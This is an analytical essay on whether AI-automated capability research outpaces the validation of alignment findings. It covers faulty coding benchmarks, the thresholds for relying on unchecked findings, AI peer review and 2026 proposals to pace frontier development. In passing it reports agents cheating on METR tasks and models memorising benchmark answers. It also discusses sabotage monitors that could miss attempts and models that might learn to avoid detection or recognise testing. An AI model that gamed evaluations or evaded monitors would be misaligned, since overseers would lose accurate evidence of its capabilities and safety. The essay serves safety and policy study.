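| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. METR measured a doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023, so the gap equals about 20 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but based this on scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

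More time would not settle which figure is right, because people can disagree about whether an agent that finds the hidden answer has shown considerable skill or hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to test. Reviewers also have to decide whether each suspicious run was cheating, by asking whether the model followed the intent of its instructions. That is close to an alignment judgement, so a capability score can depend on the kind of check that makes alignment research slow.

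Faults in the tests can be just as serious. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second review, in which engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many had tests that reject correct fixes. For example, one problem's tests require a function with a particular name that isn't in the problem description.

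That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16 per cent of the set. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of them, it could score at most 84 per cent. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so at least some of the apparent slowdown may have come from the test.

All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required and correctly identified the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

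OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, because only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound. Some broken tasks let incomplete fixes pass. Others have overly strict tests, which a model might pass by guessing or remembering the details. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

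AI also made the second audit easier, because OpenAI's agents could inspect the code, run the tests and study failed attempts. After their work and a researcher's review, the company counted 200 broken tasks. Human engineers, working separately on the same suspicious tasks, counted 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review chose it in 4.1 per cent. Agents can speed up benchmark checks, but here they were less likely to notice faults that inflate a model's score.

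The two audits are evidence that some answers are checked wrongly, which matters less to a developer choosing between two training recipes than to someone forecasting progress. Suppose a new recipe solves an additional 5 per cent of the 418 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI did not find faulty, and neither recipe solves any of the 82 faulty ones. The measured gain is 5 × 418/500 ≈ 4.2 points, which is too small, but the better recipe still scores higher. Memorised answers are more dangerous, particularly when the change is a new mix of training data. A mix that happens to include the solutions could beat one that teaches more programming, and repeating the comparison with other random seeds would give the same wrong result.

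### From a score to useful work

A correct score can still be a poor guide to what a model will do in real work, and the gap may be large even inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the real tasks AI can handle are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He reports that the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of the chart predicts. Naam is a commentator, and his data may understate progress, because employees may give AI harder work as it improves and so keep its success rate down. But METR accepts much of the underlying point. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

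In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October, Infobae reports. METR considered these answers very weak evidence and estimated about a doubling from the company's results. The two figures needn't conflict. If half of a researcher's job becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

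Even METR's estimate took 11 weeks and remained very uncertain. It is far easier to find out whether one training recipe beats another on a benchmark than to find out how much faster a company's research has become. The second question matters more to the safety gap, because the gap grows only if AI speeds up capability research more than validation.

### Ten research areas, scored

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, the forecast that Shah was commenting on, is one of the few attempts to quantify the comparison. Its author chose five areas of safety research and five of capability research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven weighted factors. A higher score meant that AI could speed up the area more easily. The weighted average was 6.45 for the capability areas and 5.21 for the safety areas.

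Averaging his scores within each group shows where the difference of 1.24 comes from. Each figure in the last column is the difference between the two groups' averages, multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of the weights.

| Factor | Weight | Capability areas | Safety areas | Contribution to capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 7.50 | 3.43 | +1.18 |
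| Little need for compute | 2.5 | 4.45 | 8.07 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 7.09 | 4.94 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.57 | 5.52 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 9.13 | 3.95 | +0.30 |
| Low risk that scheming AI spoils the work | 0.4 | 8.60 | 1.20 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 6.80 | 3.25 | +0.08 |

Capability research's largest advantage is better feedback, and the author says this influenced him most. But safety research needs much less compute, which almost cancels that advantage. Most of capability research's remaining lead comes from the greater role of routine engineering in its work, companies' incentives and a lower risk of sabotage.

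Pre-training scores high on one of the two large factors, feedback (7.50), but low on the other, compute (2.12), because its experiments need so much of it. Perplexity may be quick to calculate, but researchers first have to train the model. Pre-training's total of 5.37 is lower than the totals for three of the safety areas: interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings (5.53), AI control, which means using AI safely even if it is untrustworthy (5.78), and dangerous capability evaluations (5.93).

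Agent scaffolding has the highest total score, 7.35, and also scores 7.50 for feedback. Shah's objection should apply here, since better scaffolding is often meant to let agents do longer tasks. Suppose long tasks lowered the feedback scores for scaffolding, post-training and data generation to 3.43, the average for safety areas. The capability areas' average feedback score would fall from 7.50 to about 5.38. Their overall lead over the safety areas would fall by half, from 1.24 to about 0.62, but they would still be ahead.

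The numbers in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* are weak evidence, however. The author skimmed papers and read AI-generated research reports before scoring the areas, then averaged his scores with those from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own five-eighths of the weight. The inputs are therefore his and the chatbots' judgements, not measurements of how fast research has gone, and he says that his conclusions are sensitive to the weights. When a reader pointed out that the capability areas all belong to the current way of building language models, he agreed that his forecast would become much less relevant if progress came from a different approach.

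The model also leaves out human bottlenecks during research and how much of the work can run in parallel, both of which are important for comparing validation lags. An area could score well because agents can do most of the work, even if a few people still have to approve every result.

### What a wrong result costs

A defender of the widening-gap argument can accept most of this evidence and still reply that capability researchers don't need to be right every time. If a company adopts a useless training recipe because of a misleading score, it usually loses a training run. If the mistake reaches a product, customers eventually find that the model is no better at their work, and some stop paying for it. But if developers wrongly judge a sufficiently powerful model to be safe, they may not get a second try, which is why Griffin's trade-off between direct and safe feedback is so much worse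 for alignment.

This tolerance for error makes capability research faster. Suppose a company can adopt ten changes a month after a quick check that is right 70 per cent of the time, or four a month after a thorough check that is always right. If each good change adds one point of capability and each bad one adds nothing, the company gains seven points a month with the quick check, despite adopting three bad changes, and four with the thorough one.

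The same difference affects how much evidence a developer needs. Let b be the benefit of acting on a true result, c the cost of acting on a false one, and p the probability that the result is true. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c/(b + c)

If acting on a wrong result would do as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, a developer needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of the result. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the developer needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. Suppose the first threshold applies to a capability result and the second to an alignment finding. Both start at even odds, and each day an independent test triples the odds if it is favourable. After one favourable test the probability is 75 per cent, and the company can adopt the capability result. The alignment finding needs five, because four raise the probability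 only to 98.8 per cent (odds of 81 to 1), while five raise it to 99.6 per cent (243 to 1). Validation therefore takes five times as long, even though the tests are equally fast. If the tests share a doubtful assumption, the probability may never reach 99 per cent.

Validation means gathering enough evidence to act, so the harm a mistake could do is one cause of the validation lag. This need not delay every alignment finding. A company that can quickly withdraw or retrain a model risks little by being wrong about a small reduction in sycophancy, so it can adopt a fix for sycophancy almost as readily as a coding improvement.

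Developers learn less from revenue and use than the reply suggests. A new model usually combines many changes, and its sales also depend on price and competition, so a disappointing year doesn't show which change was at fault. Developers can test each change by retraining the model without it, but each test requires another training run. Some useless changes probably stay in use for years. This slows capability research and makes it more wasteful than benchmark scores suggest, but a company can keep improving its models without ever finding those mistakes.

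The reply also fails when developers use a capability measurement to decide how dangerous a model is. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. If a judgment like that were wrong, a company could use a dangerous model without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI warns that faulty evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Overestimating a model's capabilities usually wastes money, but underestimating them could be as hard to reverse as wrongly believing that the model is aligned. Poor capability tests can also hide the size of the safety gap, because to measure it a developer needs to know both how capable its newest model is and how much evidence of safety it has.

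Some of the difference in speed remains despite these objections. Capability researchers can quickly confirm a gain in efficiency or perplexity once the model is trained, and they can often confirm improvements on short programming tasks with sound automatic tests. Reliably measuring gains on long or open-ended work takes new tasks, human review and evidence from real use, much as confirming an alignment finding does. Researchers can also test many alignment fixes within a day, so the difference in testing speed looks smaller than the original premise suggests. This is a rough judgement, because no study has timed both kinds of validation in the same company.

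The widening-gap argument also works with the weaker premise that developers can *act on* most capability gains quickly, whether or not they have confirmed them. The evidence supports this version better. Companies kept releasing stronger models while their main coding benchmarks were faulty, and the benchmarks' errors did not stop the models from improving. For the most capable models, much of the remaining asymmetry is in the consequences of error, and faster tests would not remove it. Even a large improvement in a model's measured behaviour might not reassure evaluators. METR considered it a good sign that Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to find, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learnt to avoid detection.

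## Using alignment work before it is fully checked

One reply to the widening-gap argument starts from the point that the harm a false alignment finding could do depends on what a developer uses it for. Suppose a company will release its next model in four months whatever its alignment team finds. Its agents have a training method that probably makes models less likely to obey instructions hidden in web pages, but fully checking it will take six months. If the company waits for the check, it will release the model without the method, and its customers will get a model that is probably easier to hijack. Throttling reliance on the method would not have slowed any capability gain in this case.

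The reply assumes that the company would train and release the model with or without the finding, and it is strong when that is true. It fails when the company would otherwise hold the model back, because the finding then allows capabilities to advance.

### What happens if the finding is false

Suppose agents have designed a new monitor, a program that reads what a model does and flags attempts at sabotage. They report that it catches 95 per cent of attempts, while the company's existing monitor catches 80. If the report is wrong, the new monitor catches only 50. (These figures are invented.)

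The company could treat a flag from the new monitor as a warning. If the flag is false, people waste a few days investigating it. Carlsmith thinks such evidence of danger would be valuable even if no amount of automated research could solve alignment, because it could help persuade people to respond. A false warning does more harm if it stops a large training run, or if warnings come so often that staff ignore them.

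The company could also run the new monitor alongside the old one. In the worst case, the two together catch only what the better one would catch alone. The company then misses 5 per cent of attempts if the report is right and 20 per cent, the same as now, if it is wrong. Running both takes more computing and produces more false alarms, but it doesn't reduce protection unless people relax other precautions because they now have two monitors.

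Replacing the old monitor would be cheaper, but the company would miss 50 per cent of attempts if the report is wrong. Finally, it could run a stronger model under the new monitor, see few flags and decide on that basis to release the model. If the monitor is missing half of all sabotage, the company may release a model that does irreversible harm.

The earlier rule for acting on uncertain results turns these differences into thresholds. With p the probability that a finding is sound, B the benefit if it is and C the loss if it isn't, relying on it pays on average when

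pB > (1 − p)C, which means C/B < p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the rule allows a loss of up to four times the benefit. Replacing the monitor would cut missed attempts by 15 percentage points if the finding is right and raise them by 30 if it is wrong, so C = 2B. The rule favours replacing it, because 0.8B is more than 0.2 × 2B = 0.4B. If releasing the stronger model could do 50 times as much harm as good, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50B = 10B, which is more than the expected benefit of 0.8B, and the company should not rely on the finding. The ratios for the other two uses below are guesses.

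| Use of the finding | Loss if it is false | Probability of soundness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that starts an investigation | 0.1B | Over 9 per cent |
| Added safeguard | 0.2B | Over 17 per cent |
| Replacement for a safeguard | 2B | Over 67 per cent |
| Licence to release a stronger model | 50B | Over 98 per cent |

A use that passes the threshold may not be the best one available. At p = 0.8, replacing the old monitor with the new one cuts the expected share of missed attempts from 20 per cent to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 per cent. Running both cuts it to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent or less. A company that can run both should keep the old monitor until it has checked the new one.

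The rule also compares relying on a finding with never using it, but a company that waits can still use the finding later. Suppose a finding would be useful for 720 days and the check takes 180. Using it immediately instead of waiting adds only the first 180 days of use, a quarter of the total benefit. If the company can reverse a mistake as soon as the check exposes it, the harm also lasts only 180 days, and the ratio of loss to benefit hardly changes. But if the harm is permanent, the loss does not shrink, so a loss twice the total benefit is eight times the benefit of starting early, and at p = 0.8 the company should wait. The case for early use is stronger for findings that will stop being useful before the check ends, because waiting would lose all their benefit.

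### Why p is hard to estimate

To estimate p, a developer could start with how often research findings hold up in general. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites large projects that replicated 36 per cent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 per cent in experimental economics. Neither rate would justify replacing the monitor. Machine-learning experiments are easier to repeat, but published papers still contain many mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Over half concerned mathematics or formulas. A paper can contain a wrong formula and still reach a correct conclusion, so this count can't be converted into a value for p.

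A company could instead follow a random sample of its own agents' findings through full validation. If 45 out of 50 held up, p would very probably be above 67 per cent, which is enough to justify replacing a safeguard. The 98 per cent threshold is much harder to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of findings are false, the company would need to check about 150 and find no failures (by the rule of three, 3/150 = 2 per cent). Reviewers who validate 20 findings a month would need seven and a half months, and the company might have replaced the agents by then.

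Asking the agents how confident they are may not help much. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts and language models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 20 per cent of the time, and some models did slightly better. But the experts knew which of their predictions to trust, and the models did not. The experts were right 80 per cent of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5 per cent of the time on those they considered unpredictable. Newer models may have improved, but a developer would need a record of an agent's past predictions before treating its "90 per cent sure" as a probability.

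Uncertainty about p matters far less for some uses than others. A company deciding whether to replace the monitor would make the same choice at p = 0.75 as at p = 0.95. For the licence, p = 0.99 gives an expected gain of 0.99B − 0.5B = 0.49B, while p = 0.97 gives an expected loss of 1.5B − 0.97B = 0.53B, and a company will rarely have enough evidence to distinguish these values. But a rough estimate of p is enough for it to rely on many findings for warnings and added safeguards. This is the best reason for grading reliance by use instead of applying one limit to everything.

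### Reviewing research while it continues

In Carlsmith's arrangement, people evaluate automated research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This keeps people involved without making the agents wait. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that they have to find the problem before it is "too late".

Slow review delays good work if findings need a reviewer's approval before anyone may use them, but it lets bad work spread if agents may build on anything that nobody has rejected. While the damage is confined to research, people can usually repair it by discarding some experiments. It is too late once a false finding has shaped a model that the company can't withdraw, or one that now helps to review its successors. A company could reduce this danger by recording which experiments, training runs and safeguards depend on each finding, so that it knows what to undo.

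Gusev and Bernal Neira saw how quickly reviewers can fall behind. They gave groups of commercially available agents, whose subscriptions cost $800 a month, a broad area of research, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within a day, one run had produced more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. Within weeks they had material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, which they estimate would take months to review fully. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they haven't checked enough to say how much of the rest is sound.

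Their agents worked on theory, where a computer can verify some of the proofs step by step. Most alignment findings can't be checked this way, so a similar amount of alignment research would leave more for people to judge.

Even careful reviewers miss most errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. Suppose a finding has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and a reviewer would notice a fatal flaw 30 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer approves it, the probability rises only to

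0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 85 per cent

Three reviewers who err independently would raise it to about 92 per cent, still too low for the licence.

Pressure on reviewers can make their approval even less reliable. Bowkis and colleagues support their worry about hurried reviewers with a review of research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. If work continues unless someone objects, a reviewer also has to justify interrupting it, perhaps shortly before a release, while approving a flawed finding attracts no attention until something goes wrong. Carlsmith's arrangement therefore suits research that a company can still discard, but a release should require explicit approval.

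### Faster ways to check findings

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that could make review faster or measure how reliable it is. In one, a team prompts an agent to hide mistakes in a body of research, and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. Because the organisers know where the mistakes are, they can count the ones the reviewers miss and see which types they are.

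To test AI reviewers, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found no further errors, but combining different models helped a great deal. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A similar omission in an alignment paper, such as leaving out 20 failed training runs, could make a lucky result look reliable.

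If a finding with an 80 per cent chance of being right passed a check that catches 93 per cent of fatal flaws, that chance would rise to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.07) ≈ 98.3 per cent, just over the threshold for the licence. But this assumes a clean report, which AI reviewers rarely give. The eleven systems in Litvak's comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, presumably with many duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong, so people would still have to decide which ones mattered.

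*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested how many errors AI reviewers catch and how often they raise false alarms. The study used agents to insert 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The best systems found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning. On unaltered copies, most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent. But the inserted errors were all objective ones that a reviewer could point to in the text, and the count of false alarms left out comments that were open to interpretation. Alignment findings often fail on a matter of interpretation, such as whether a benchmark measures honesty. The results support using AI to catch wrong numbers, faulty formulas and contradictions, so that people have more time for questions of interpretation.

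Another proposal uses finished research whose results the agents have not seen. Bowkis and colleagues would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project and see how well, compared with people, it continues the work. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent results in the field with an AI's help. In both cases, researchers can compare the answer with one they already have.

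The nearest measurements are of how well models predict the results of machine-learning experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) presents a test in which a model picks which of two research ideas worked better. The test uses 1,585 pairs of published ideas, plus unpublished projects that no model could have memorised. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent models could predict the effect of each of 269 proposed changes on a score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall in 82 per cent of cases. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the idea Claude ranked highest would on average deliver √0.49 = 70 per cent of the best idea's gain over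 the average idea.

Records of past experiments can improve such predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 of them. In one setting, records from other projects reduced selection regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best one available, by 78 per cent. With a fixed number of experiments, records from the same project raised the agents' best gain by 15.8 per cent.

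These are real gains in choosing what to test, and a developer could use the same approach to decide which alignment findings deserve a long trial. But the experiments had numerical scores, and a prediction that is right 82 per cent of the time can't replace the trial. Alignment also has few settled answers to its harder questions, and each new model's training data may already include the latest answers.

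Bowkis and colleagues propose a third experiment, for work that only specialists can judge. Non-experts judge the work with various kinds of AI help, and experts grade their verdicts. If a debate between two AI systems raises the non-experts' accuracy from 60 to 85 per cent, researchers learn how much debate helps on that task. They still have to assume that debate would help experts as much on work that is beyond them. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, even if AI divided the job into small tasks.

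The last proposal would condense a large body of research into a few new results for people to check. One agent reads all the research and produces the new results. A second agent sees only those results and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the condensed version scores. Reviewers might then read five papers instead of 500, with fewer overlaps to untangle. But the score measures how well the condensed version represents the original conclusions, not whether they are true. If all 500 papers rely on a faulty honesty test, a condensed version can get a perfect score by conveying their faulty conclusions, so reviewers would still need to run a new test of the main claims.

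All of these methods mainly save reviewers' time, and none of them shortens the long trials and later training that also hold up validation.

### Judgement and institutions

Faster checking also requires someone to decide what to check. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (March 2026) argued that alignment research mainly lacks people who can turn vague concerns into precise questions and judge which questions matter. An agent can train a model to a specification, but it is much harder to define deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Africa says that three of five research agendas had yet to find the right precise questions. He expected AI to automate nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but to make turning concerns into precise questions only about twice as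 fast over 18 months.

If he is right, judgement limits how far automation can shorten validation, just as long trials do. Suppose a 180-day validation is half technical work, which becomes 20 times as fast, and half judgement, which becomes twice as fast. Validation then takes 90/20 + 90/2 = 49.5 days, 45 of them spent on judgement.

Africa acknowledges that the quantitative evidence on formalisation is thin and relies largely on conversations with researchers. Some of his other evidence soon became outdated. He expected AI to take longer to automate mathematical work than machine-learning experiments, and noted that the best model solved 37.5 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on a revised set. But those problems came with precise questions, so the score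 is weak evidence of whether AI can choose good ones. The study by Chen and colleagues fits his view fairly well, since people chose the failures and validated the benchmarks before the agents began.

Africa also thinks that new ways to check alignment claims would speed up this work more than anything else. For example, a tool that quickly derived testable predictions from a proposed definition would let researchers discard bad definitions without months of argument. Better validation methods could therefore ease the shortages of both judgement and reviewers' time.

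*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers matter more than a lack of intelligence. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up along with AI's capabilities, an assumption that has led some forecasters to expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

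The claim is plausible for validation, because a company can start a thousand more agents in an afternoon but can't recruit and train a department of reviewers that quickly. Reviewers also need access to the models, computing power to run their own tests and the authority to stop a release. Graded reliance depends on the same reviewing capacity. If a company adopts a safeguard at p = 0.8 because it expects to be able to reverse a mistake, someone has to keep checking the safeguard afterward and be able to withdraw it if it fails.

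## Holding capabilities still while alignment work is checked

A company that can't recruit reviewers quickly can still give the ones it has more time. In the comparison of three policies, a capability hold closed the safety gap because the company built nothing new while its reviewers caught up. That example treated the hold as a single decision, but in practice a company improves its models in several ways at once and would have to decide which of them to stop.

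### What a hold has to specify

A company can improve its models through pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and small experiments that lead to better methods for both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gains one point of capability a month: 0.4 from larger pre-training runs, 0.3 from RL and 0.3 from better methods. If it takes six months to validate its alignment findings, the validated findings come from models six points less capable than its current ones. Stopping all three kinds of work for six months closes that gap. If the company stops only pre-training, it gains another 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points while reviewers check the findings from the models it had at the start, so the gap shrinks only from 6 points to 3.6.

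Alignment experiments have to continue during the hold, or it only postpones the problem. Many can run on copies of an existing model, but others retrain the model, often with RL. A ban on RL therefore needs an exception for those experiments, and someone has to judge which runs qualify.

Whoever makes these judgements needs both knowledge and independence. Executives know the most about their company's research but lose money by stopping it. Outside evaluators have less money at stake but depend on the company for access. A government can bind every company in its territory, though it may take years to pass a law and hire people who can apply it.

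A hold on capabilities work can end on a set date or when a model passes a test. With a set date, everyone knows when work will resume, but it resumes even if reviewers have learnt nothing. A hold that depends on a test is only as reliable as the test. A company could combine the two by setting a minimum period and then requiring a pass. It should also say beforehand what it will do if the evidence remains inconclusive.

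### What the 2026 proposals would stop

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro described how AI might come to design its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Quartz (2026) reported that they wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The essay offered few specifics beyond a loose comparison with treaties on nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Later that summer, more than 1,300 employees of US AI companies signed an open letter, which Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describe as a request for government help in developing tools to "pace" automated AI research.

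The think tank's own plan would not stop any research yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes first deciding at what point automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would offer it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the plan, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so for now they recommend preparations that would be useful anyway, such as more disclosure by companies and technology for verifying international agreements.

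*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress but said this did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. These evaluators would work inside the company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

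OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks later, proposes that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any individual frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI aspires to safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

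Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, favours slowing down now. He sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, but spoke only for himself in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, which he and Wiblin published with an introduction. He argues that existing fixes for misaligned behaviour are promising but partial, and that developers may need to slow or stop development on its current path. According to Wiblin's summary, the slowdown should last until people have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most.

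As a smaller step, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before applying it to capability research.

| Proposal | What stops or slows | What continues | Who decides | When it applies or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fist and colleagues | The riskiest automated research | Safety work, and wider use of existing AI | Government, through incentives to companies | Applies once research passes a threshold for severe risk |
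| Amodei, September | The rate of capability progress | Training, at a slower pace | Companies and embedded evaluators, later governments | Ends for each model once evaluators confirm adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | A frontier RL run without safety documentation | Work other than RL training | OpenAI | Ends when the documentation supports continuing |
| Christiano | Development on its current path | Work on security, governance and risk management | Companies and governments, through shared standards and international coordination | Ends when people could reliably stop later |
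| Safety research first | Use of a new model for capability research | Safety research with the new model, and capability research with older ones | The company | Ends after a month |

Only OpenAI's rule makes stopping the default for a particular run, but it covers just one stage of development. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the rule applies to reinforcement learning and not to deployment inside or outside the company. The guidelines recommend limits on how often a model may recognise that developers are testing it, and blocking training when a model exceeds them. They also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade its work, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning. Both recommendations address known weaknesses in alignment tests, so preparing the documentation should produce some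 of the evidence that a hold is meant to give developers time to gather.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, made his general call for pacing specific by recommending that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to improve its successors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a shorter commitment from Anthropic itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on the capabilities of future models. This resembles the one-month proposal, but leaves open whether safety researchers use the new model during the wait.

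A waiting period delays research by less than its full length because older models keep working. Suppose that the new model would do capability research s times as fast as its predecessor. During a wait of w days, the predecessor does as much as the new model would have done in w/s days, so the company loses

w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model is twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays progress by 7 days and a 60- to 90-day wait delays it by 30 to 45. If the new model is only 10 per cent faster, the 14-day wait delays progress by just over one day. The rule has little effect while models improve slowly, but delays progress by nearly the whole wait when each model is much faster than the last. That fits Amodei's aim of preventing self-improvement from "accelerating out of control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

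Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the commitment is far too small. He supposes that rapid self-improvement would reach the level that worries him after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

Two weeks is enough for some useful checks, such as a typical METR evaluation or an experiment like the one Claude Sonnet 5 ran on an early Opus 4.8, but it would cover only 8 per cent of the 180-day validation in the earlier examples. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cover a third to a half. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said on 3 December that legislation could also lengthen it, as Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit'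 On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports.

Ordinary holds deprive alignment researchers of stronger assistants. The wait also helps with this problem if the safety team can use the new model while the capability team can't. However, nobody has checked the model when the wait begins, so researchers would have little reason to trust its judgement about safety. They could still use it to write code or search for faults in other models, and check those results themselves.

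### Who could stop the work, and what would let it restart

A waiting period is useful only if someone can confirm that the company observes it, as Sellitto acknowledged. Anthropic's answer is to use embedded evaluators, and it has begun working with them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but says that evaluators have received less than the promised employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also asks what a company would have to do after a bad audit. Under Amodei's framework for legislation, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Companies would also have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Rediff adds that governments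 could pause training or deployment.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI considers the most promising basis for these thresholds to be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

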